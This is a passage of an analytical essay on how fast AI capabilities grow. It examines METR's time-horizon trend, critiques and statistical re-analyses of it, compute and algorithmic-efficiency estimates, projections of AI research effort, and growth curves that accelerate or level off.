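A quantity growing by a steady percentage makes a straight line on such a plot, and its doubling time is ln 2 / b. The estimated doubling time was 212 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 171 to 249. The researchers calculated the interval by redrawing their task families, tasks and runs at random 10,000 times and recalculating the doubling time each time. The interval therefore reflects chance in which tasks the suite included, but not the possibility that all such tasks differ from real work.

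If the horizon doubles every 212 days, it grows by a factor of 3.3 each year. The ends of the interval correspond to annual growth of 176 and 339 percent. At 30 percent annual growth, the horizon would double every 2.6 years, which is almost four times the longest doubling time in the interval. The table shows the effect of this difference, starting from a one-hour horizon. The last column uses METR's figure of 167 working hours in a month.

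| Growth of the time horizon | After one year | After three years | Time to reach one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 1.3 hours | 2.2 hours | 19.5 years |
| Doubling every seven months (228%) | 3.3 hours | 35 hours | 4.3 years |
| Doubling every four months (700%) | 8 hours | 512 hours | 2.5 years |

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR's human times were all ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and every point on the plot would be higher by ln 10, but the slope of the line would not change. A percentage error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the slope.

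### METR's estimates in 2026

In January, METR (2026) released a new version with 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, up from 14, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. By then, newer models had brought the long-run doubling time on the old tasks down to 196 days. The new tasks shortened the doubling time for recent years but left the long-run figure unchanged, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models.

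| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, old tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 260% | 260% |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 360% | 590% |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 920% | 1,600% |

The change in the trend since 2023 came mostly from the new tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. METR described progress as 20 percent more rapid, which is roughly the percentage by which the doubling time fell. The same revision is much larger when stated as annual growth.

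By February the new set of tasks was already too easy. Testers need tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to measure its horizon, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest they had. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had come out two months earlier with a horizon half as long. The central estimate therefore implies a doubling in two months, which would be a 64-fold rise in a year, while the bottom of the interval implies no progress over GPT-5.2.

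METR (2026) described its enlarged task set as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR had published no further update by early October, so anyone extending the trend line in those months lacked measurements of the strongest models.

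METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When asked to design new tests for AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

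Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot, but the 2025 paper found seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023, so the doubling time depends on which years the estimate covers.

### The required success rate

Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 shortens every horizon, but it need not change the growth rate. In METR's formula, the 80 percent horizon is h / 4^(1/β), where h is the 50 percent horizon. If β is the same for every model, the 80 percent horizon is always the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon, and both grow equally fast. Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time for both, 213 days at 80 percent and 212 at 50. At 99 percent success, horizons are far shorter. With a β of 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would be 59 minutes divided by 99, or about 36 seconds. METR does not report 99 percent horizons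 because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

Internal data from AI companies suggest that β is not always constant. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

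Fitting METR's curve to those four numbers, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric mean of its limits, gives a 50 percent horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or growth of about 420 percent a year. On the same curves, the 80 percent horizon rose from 13 to 16 minutes, or about 55 percent a year. The two rates differ because success on the longer tasks improved more than a constant β would allow. β fell from 1.0 to 0.66, which made the October curve flatter.

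Of these measurements of task length, the 55 percent is the closest to 30, but it is unreliable. Two points are too few to check whether the curve has the right shape, and tasks of 13 to 16 minutes are far outside the range of the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 34 percent instead of 35, the 80 percent horizon would have grown by about 120 percent a year. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

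Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also puts OpenAI's 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and Google's at about nine. Horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If these ratios were constant, the growth rate would be the same, but Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short period, but the data cover the work that would speed up AI development, which few public tests measure.

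### Which models and which tasks

METR draws its trend through the models that were the best available when they came out. Of the 33 models it had measured on the old tasks, 17 qualified. METR does not test every release, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no horizon yet. If the testers miss a leading model, the line near that date is based on weaker ones.

The starting year matters even more, as the table of METR's estimates shows. A long period averages over changes of pace, but a short one includes few models. Before writing the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024 and found a doubling time of about three months. They decided this was too little data to extrapolate from safely, so they wrote the shortest tasks to measure models back to 2019.

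To test how the choice of tasks affects the result, METR applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real open-source software projects. Horizons there doubled in about 70 days (37-fold growth a year), compared with 104 days (11-fold) on METR's own tasks using 2024 models. METR attributed much of the difference to the benchmark's time estimates, which came from annotators' judgment instead of from timing people. The annotators underestimated the easiest tasks the most, which made the weaker, earlier models look worse and the trend steeper.

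Real work is also messier than most tests. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 features of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and the need to coordinate in real time. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But among tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 points after January 2023 on both the messier and the tidier ones. This supports applying the growth rate to a wider range of work than the horizons themselves. However, the average task had only 3.2 of the 16 features, and the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

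Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. METR says it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are so contrived that it is hard to draw substantive conclusions from the graph.

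### How long the work takes people

Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. The choice of people does affect the horizons. On a set of changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. The models did about as well as METR's curves predicted when task length was based on the contractors' times, and worse when it was based on the maintainers' times. METR's figures therefore describe work by someone new to a project. A model with a two-hour horizon might match only 10 or 20 minutes of work by someone who knows the code well.

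METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the new set that take eight hours or more. It relies on estimates for the others, and those tasks determine the horizons of the newest models.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human times could affect the results. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, and about half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

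ErnestScribbler could not rule out one error that would change the slope of the trend line. If METR assigned its stronger testers to the harder tasks, their speed would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and the true growth rate would be higher than the published one. Errors in the other direction are possible too, but to lower the rate from 228 percent to 30, they would have to be so large that a task METR lists as ten times longer than another would take people only 1.7 times longer.

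### A statistical re-analysis

METR's formula assumes that each doubling in length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether from two minutes to four or from eight hours to 16. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's data for 26 AI models and 228 tasks. Their paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the formula's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve fitted to the data, on the condition that longer tasks never became easier.

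The first of the two fitted versions changes only the curve. The second also gives each task its own difficulty, so two one-hour tasks can differ, and treats repeated runs of a model on the same task as related. In 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, every run succeeded or every run failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. Running a model eight times on one task therefore provides much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

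To compare the versions, Nguyen and Fithian hid a fifth of the 79 task families, fitted the formulas to the rest and predicted the hidden results, then repeated this for each of the other fifths. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both of their versions did better than a formula like METR's on all 12, mainly because they better predicted the results of models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

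In the fitted curve, difficulty hardly rises for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long and rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have similar success rates at every task length. Much of the increase from GPT-4's 4 minutes in 2023 to o1's 40 minutes at the end of 2024 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon.

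Their second version also estimates each model's ability directly, on a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit. When they rescaled those abilities to fit METR's published horizons, the two agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). The second version's own horizons matched METR's less closely. METR's straight-line formula may therefore be measuring general ability on the tasks and expressing it in minutes, which are accurate only on average.

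None of this overturns METR's trend. The fitting does not use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, although other analysts argue that the same data fit an S-curve. Nguyen and Fithian do warn that beyond 30 hours, there may also be stretches where difficulty barely rises with task length and others where it rises steeply. Where it barely rises, the horizon could jump with little change in ability.

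### From "three times longer" to "three times more capable"

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) treat growth in task length as growth in capability. They convert METR's seven-month doubling time to growth of over 200 percent a year and conclude that AI systems are "becoming over three times more capable each year". On that basis they expect AI to be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years, and by 2030 to be 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. They add that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

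The arithmetic is right, since 3.3 to the sixth power is more than 1,000. But METR measured the length of tasks, so a claim about capability also assumes that a model is three times as capable if it can complete tasks three times as long.

O'Neill and colleagues' own article gives a reason to doubt this, because the growth rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5 depends on which of its measures is used. Their projection implies that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. Elsewhere they cite a framework that scores AI across ten kinds of mental ability, on which GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, about 2.1 times as much. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so the projection implies growth of about 280 percent a year, while the scores imply 36 percent, close to the claimed 30. The 36 percent rate could not last, because the score cannot pass 100.

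The estimated rate of capability growth depends on the relationship we assume between capability and task length. If capability is proportional to task length raised to some power k, and task length grows by a factor of 3.28 a year, then capability grows by a factor of 3.28^k a year.

| Power k | Gain in capability when tasks become ten times longer | Growth in capability per year |
|---|---|---|
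| 2 | 100 times | 977% |
| 1 (O'Neill and colleagues' assumption) | 10 times | 228% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 81% |
| 0.22 | 1.7 times | 30% |

METR's data cannot show which row is right, because they record which tasks a model completes, not how much more ability a longer task requires. Someone who believes that capability grows 30 percent a year can accept all of METR's measurements and choose k = 0.22, though that choice needs a justification, as does k = 1. If capability instead rises with the logarithm of length, it gains a fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth rate is not constant.

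The best argument for k = 1 is that a model that completes a three-hour task saves three times as much labour per success as one that completes a one-hour task. But the total saved also depends on how many tasks the model can do and how often it fails, and a longer horizon is not the same as a larger amount of work. METR points out that 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task, because 1,000 people could share them out. Its long tasks are ones that nobody can easily divide, such as debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

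Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, rejects every row of such a table, arguing that all existing measures, including benchmark scores, capture something related to capability but clearly not identical to it. Researchers would need at least an interval scale of capability to say whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down, and Lewis thinks none exists. A claim of 30 percent a year would need a ratio scale.

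## Estimating a rate from computing power, algorithms and output

The time horizon measures what AI systems can do. A forecaster can also estimate the rate of growth from what developers put into those systems, mainly computation and better training methods. Computation has a natural unit and a true zero, so its yearly growth is well defined, but converting that growth into growth in ability is hard.

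### Training computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6. That is growth of 400 percent a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

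Epoch AI uses this method in *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024). It keeps a database of notable models, which it defines as those with a highly cited paper, a record score on a recognised test, historical importance or many users. It estimates growth by fitting a straight line, as METR does for time horizons, and the slope depends on which models and years it includes.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90 percent interval |
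|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest at each date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4-fold | 1.5 to 11.8 |

The researchers also checked the rate against GPT-4. Training GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Growth of 4-fold a year from there gives 1 × 10²⁵ by March 2023, and 5-fold gives 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4, released that month, took about 2 × 10²⁵. Growth of 30 percent a year would have given about 6 × 10²³, roughly a thirtieth of GPT-4's figure.

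Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI breakdown for leading models since 2018, in which the number of chips rose 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Over a longer record, chip speed has grown 36 percent a year, and the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers has grown 34 percent. An undated set of slides, *AI accelerating AI progress*, splits an older estimate of 4-fold growth into 3-fold from more spending and 1.3-fold from cheaper computation. Faster and cheaper chips therefore add roughly 30 to 40 percent a year, the smallest part of the growth in training compute.

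### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance. If it improves 3-fold a year, matching last year's model takes a third of the compute. Estimates of this rate vary far more than estimates of compute growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3-fold to 60-fold.

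The 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI.) The method is to pick a level of performance, list the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier one, and fit a line to the falling compute. Each level gives its own rate, and the 60 is an average of these rates, weighted by the author's subjective judgment. This figure measures how fast others can catch up with an existing ability, and the best models do not necessarily advance at the same speed.

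Each line is based on a handful of models, so a single pair can produce an absurd rate. Anson Ho, who also led the Rosetta Stone work, gives an example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026): GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. A 5-fold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

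The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once. For the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues used

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability on their scale, F is its training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. With k fixed at the average of 0.168, they calculated b for every leading model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on k. The separate LLaMA generations give 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

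A third method uses prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling cost of reaching a given benchmark score, using only open models to limit the effect of competition on prices. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it finds an efficiency gain of about 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with an Epoch AI estimate and a guess by Dario Amodei, and all three imply that the compute requirement halves every six to eight months.

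Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This is higher than most published figures partly because it includes post-training, the stage that turned ordinary language models into reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 10 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on three tests of science and mathematics. Most estimates leave out such gains because companies publish little about the compute they use in post-training.

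The word "algorithms" may also be misleading. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, including text that larger models generate for smaller ones to learn from. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model that learned from a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the compute.

Some algorithmic progress may also come from growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. Both save more compute in larger training runs. In the paper's experiments, as Ho describes them, a Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending that trend to 10²³ FLOP gives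 a gain of more than 20,000 times, but this is a long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸. If the trend holds, algorithmic progress would slow whenever compute stopped growing, and forecasters could not treat the two rates as independent.

### Effective compute and the 25-fold estimate

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. It is the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. With compute growing 5-fold a year and efficiency 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 12.5-fold. Ho's best guess for efficiency would raise that to 50-fold.

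In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse extended this calculation from the power of one model to the combined work of all AI systems. They estimated that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows more than 10-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use this gain to make models of a fixed ability cheaper to run, cutting running costs about 10-fold a year. Prices have fallen at about this rate. A model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and about $0.04 less than three years later, a 500-fold fall.

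MacAskill and Moorhouse then multiplied the 10 by 2.5, their estimate of yearly growth in the computing power available for running models. This gives 25-fold annual growth in what they call AI research effort, meaning the number of human researchers who would be needed to do the same work. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400 percent, while human research effort grows about 4 percent a year, so they describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster.

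They don't expect that rate to continue unchanged and give several scenarios for later growth. Each figure below is a yearly multiple, averaged over a decade except in the first row.

| Scenario | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Compute for running models | AI research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 25 or more |
| Next decade, scaling reaches its limits | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 12 or more |
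| Next decade, AI also speeds up its own development | 2.5 | 8 | 2.5 | 50 or more |
| After AI matches human research, conservative | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| After AI matches human research, aggressive | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 25 |

In the conservative case, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI does as much research as people do, and the other two trends have slowed. Research effort still grows five-fold a year, which multiplies it by almost 10 million in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold in a decade to produce a century of technological progress in that time. At 30 percent a year, it would rise 14-fold.

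The conservative case may not be conservative enough. It assumes that efficiency keeps improving 2.5-fold a year after training compute stops growing, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* would predict a slowdown in that situation. The 25-fold annual growth in research effort may also be too high. It multiplies the growth in computing power by the fall in prices, which counts some progress twice because both partly reflect cheaper chips. If the 3-fold efficiency gain from *The Price of Progress* replaces the 10-fold fall in prices, research effort grows 7.5-fold a year.

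More recent data mostly support the original figures or higher ones. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports an Epoch AI finding that the cost of answering a graduate-level science question to a fixed standard falls 13-fold a year. In Epoch AI's one-year figures for capacity, raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, close to the original 2.5, and capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6-fold, well above it.

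Research effort has a true zero, so percentage growth in it is meaningful. But it measures the amount of work, so 25 copies of one model count as 25 times the effort of one copy. If the model can't do a task, running more copies may not help.

### From compute to capability

Capability can also rise without larger training runs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is under a fifth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, a 2025 model. Ho also observed in February that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

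In the Rosetta Stone equation, capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Multiplying compute by 5 adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, whether the starting point is GPT-2 or GPT-5. Better algorithms add another 0.30 units a year, so the total is 0.57 in a year when compute grows fivefold. This is close to the measured gain of 0.55, though the agreement is partly built in, because the algorithm term, b, absorbs whatever compute doesn't explain. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the equation gives the same gain in capability every year, so the percentage growth shrinks.

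For capability to grow by a constant percentage, it would have to follow a power of compute:

capability = A × F^a

where A is a constant and a is the exponent. If compute grows 5-fold a year and capability 30 percent, then 5^a = 1.3, so a = ln 1.3 / ln 5, or 0.16. If F is effective compute, growing 12.5-fold, a is 0.10. The table shows how the exponent changes with the estimate of algorithmic progress, with training compute growing 5-fold throughout.

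| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Exponent that gives 30 percent a year | Increase in effective compute needed to double capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5-fold | 0.16 | 70-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 12.5-fold | 0.10 | 790-fold |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 0.08 | 8,000-fold |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 0.07 | 31,000-fold |

If capability grows only 30 percent a year, then the faster the inputs have grown, the weaker their effect must be. If Ho's estimate is also right, doubling capability takes 31,000 times as much effective compute.

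The time horizon, which is the length of tasks AI can do, gives a much larger exponent. METR's seven-month doubling time is growth of 3.28-fold a year, and effective compute grows 12.5-fold, so the exponent is 0.47. Task length has therefore risen roughly with the square root of effective compute. Converting this into 30 percent capability growth required assuming that capability is proportional to task length raised to the power 0.22. Since 0.47 × 0.22 is 0.10, this is equivalent to assuming that capability is proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.10.

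One version of the power relationship does give about 30 percent. On WinoGrande, the odds of a right answer are proportional to compute raised to the power k, which is 0.168. A 5-fold yearly rise in compute multiplies those odds by 5^0.168, or 1.31, so compute alone raises them 31 percent a year. That figure applies only to WinoGrande and leaves out better algorithms, which bring the total to the 73 percent calculated earlier.

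In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (24 June 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that each tenfold increase in effective compute moves AI up the range of human ability within a profession by about 1.2 standard deviations. It also allows 3 times as many copies to run 1.25 times as fast, by the same estimate. Someone one standard deviation above the average outperforms about 84 percent of the group.

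The estimate comes mainly from exams with known human scores. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations on a law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT and 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE, and Greenblatt estimated that it had 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were about one standard deviation apart in programming contests. Other evidence gives larger gains. The link between brain size and IQ implies 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero implies 2 to 4. Greenblatt describes the error bars as huge.

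At 12.5-fold growth a year, the estimate implies an annual gain of about 1.3 standard deviations. This is again a fixed amount, on a scale where the average professional is zero, so it doesn't correspond to a constant percentage. Greenblatt also considered measuring by rank, which does give a constant multiple: each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's position about 20-fold, for example from 1,000th best to 50th. The two versions differ most near the average. In a profession of two million, moving from the average to one standard deviation above it improves a person's rank about 3-fold, while moving from three to four improves it 43-fold. Greenblatt prefers standard deviations for systems far above human level but thinks rank may fit better near the top of the human range.

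### Checking against output

The results of using AI might settle the rate if the inputs can't, and revenue is the easiest result to count. Inc. Russia, citing a draft prospectus seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026. If the 2025 total is taken as the annual pace in the middle of that year, revenue grew about 11-fold in twelve months. Growth of 30 percent would have raised it to about $6 billion a year over the same period.

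Better models explain only part of that rise. Matt Murphy, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, argues that the market could keep growing without smarter models, as companies sign up more users, build AI into more products and let agents work for longer. On this view, the shortage of computing power limits sales more than the models' intelligence does. Menlo has invested in Anthropic since 2023 and benefits if others believe this, but a company can indeed sell ten times as much of the same product. Falling prices have the opposite effect, making sales growth understate the improvement in models, because a customer who needed only last year's quality would pay much less for it this year.

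Business spending on AI has also grown much faster than 30 percent a year. A mid-2025 Menlo report, which Inc. Russia also cites, found that companies' spending on direct access to AI models had recently risen from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion. The share of firms using AI would be a poor substitute for spending as a measure, since a firm that tries a chatbot once counts the same as one that hands over its programming to AI. The share also can't exceed 100 percent. If it started at 20 percent and grew 30 percent a year, it would reach that limit in about six years, whatever happened to the models.

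Measured productivity is closer to capability because it concerns work that people complete. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study of the developers of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2025, they merged very-high-effort code, meaning changes that would normally take a great deal of work, on about 2 percent of working days. A year later, the share had quadrupled to about 8 percent, whereas growth of 30 percent would have raised it to 2.6 percent. But the measure covers one project at one AI company, whose staff had the newest models and strong reasons to use them, and it counts only the largest changes.

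Sales and heavy coding work have grown several times faster than 30 percent a year, but the world economy still grows only about 3 percent a year. Better models can take years to affect output because firms must first reorganise their work, and tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. Growth near 30 percent could still turn up in one industry or one year, but it would depend on prices, chip supply and how quickly firms change their habits as well as on what the models can do.

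## Deciding whether the rate will hold

Compounding a growth rate over ten years assumes that the rate will not change. Past data can't guarantee this, and a modest change in the rate affects the forecast more than most errors in estimating it.

### Three curves that start at 30 percent

Let A be capability, set to 1 today, and let dA/dt be the speed at which it is rising. Growth of 30 percent a year is a continuous rate of ln 1.3, or 0.262. If that rate stays constant, dA/dt = 0.262 × A, and capability grows 14-fold in ten years.

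Suppose instead that the rate shrinks by a tenth each year, so that dA/dt = 0.262 × 0.9^t × A. Capability then grows only about 5-fold in ten years, and it never passes 12 times its starting value, however long the process continues. (Cutting the percentage in yearly steps, from 30 to 27 to 24.3 and so on, gives 5.9 after ten years.)

Growth could also speed up as capability rises, because more capable AI helps to build its successors. One way to write this is dA/dt = 0.262 × A^1.5, which has the solution

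A = 1 / (1 − 0.131 × t)²

The bracket shrinks to zero when t reaches 7.6 years, and from then on the curve has no finite value.

| Years from now | Shrinking rate | Constant rate | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 150 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 13.8 | no finite value |

On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 2.2 years and each later one takes 71 percent as long as the one before, so the next three take 1.6, 1.1 and 0.8 years. The intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 7.6 years. The equation must stop being accurate before then, because something it leaves out, such as the supply of chips or the time an experiment takes, would start to limit progress. The 7.6-year figure is therefore not a forecast that AI will become infinitely capable or that anything in particular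 will happen that year. It also depends heavily on the exponent, and lowering that from 1.5 to 1.25 doubles the figure to 15.2 years.

The equation does usefully predict that most of the change before the breakdown comes late. After three years the three curves are at 2.0, 2.2 and 2.7. METR's confidence interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours, and measurements that noisy could hardly tell the curves apart in time.

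Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff helps show how much warning a curve gives. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. If we apply this to capability, even the accelerating curve counts as slow, because capability more than quadruples by the end of year 4 and first doubles within a single year between years 4.2 and 5.2. After that, only 2.4 years remain before the formula breaks down.

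Some measures of capability could become infinite while what the AI can achieve stays finite. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has argued this about the time horizon. Its argument uses a graph of achievement against hours spent on a task, with one line for a person and one for an AI. The AI starts ahead because it knows more, but the person gains more from each extra hour, so the lines cross. The AI's time horizon is the number of hours at which they cross. If the AI's line becomes as steep as the person's, the lines never cross and the horizon is infinite, although the AI still achieves a finite amount in any finite time.

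A physicist who read the group's work objected that no finite system can have an infinite horizon. Chess programs are far better than any human and still can't solve endlessly long puzzles. A programmer might spend ten years of a career actually programming, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. The physicist expected ordinary exponential growth to continue past that point. The disagreement affects forecasts because a trend must bend upwards to reach infinity, and a forecaster who expects the bend will predict earlier dates from the same data.

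### Evidence that growth is slowing

The most direct case for slowing comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They took METR's time horizons for the 15 models that led the field when they came out, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-curve to them:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

In this formula, h is the horizon, d is the release date, γ is a ceiling, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for success rates. An S-curve looks exponential at first, stops steepening at its midpoint and then levels off. Kwa and colleagues tried such a curve and placed the midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

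Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison is unfair. They fitted the horizons themselves, while METR fitted the logarithms. On their scale, missing a 160-minute horizon by a tenth adds 64 times as much squared error as missing a 4-minute horizon by half, so the curve's shape depends mostly on a few recent models. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

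They also explain why growth might look exponential and then stop. Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, with fitted midpoints of November 2024 and June 2026. They prove that a product of several S-curves, evenly spaced in time, grows exponentially until the earliest one passes its midpoint. The growth rate then falls a step each time another curve levels off, and reaches zero after the last. On this view, progress has looked steady because reasoning arrived as the gains from scaling ran out, and it will stay steady only if another technology arrives in time.

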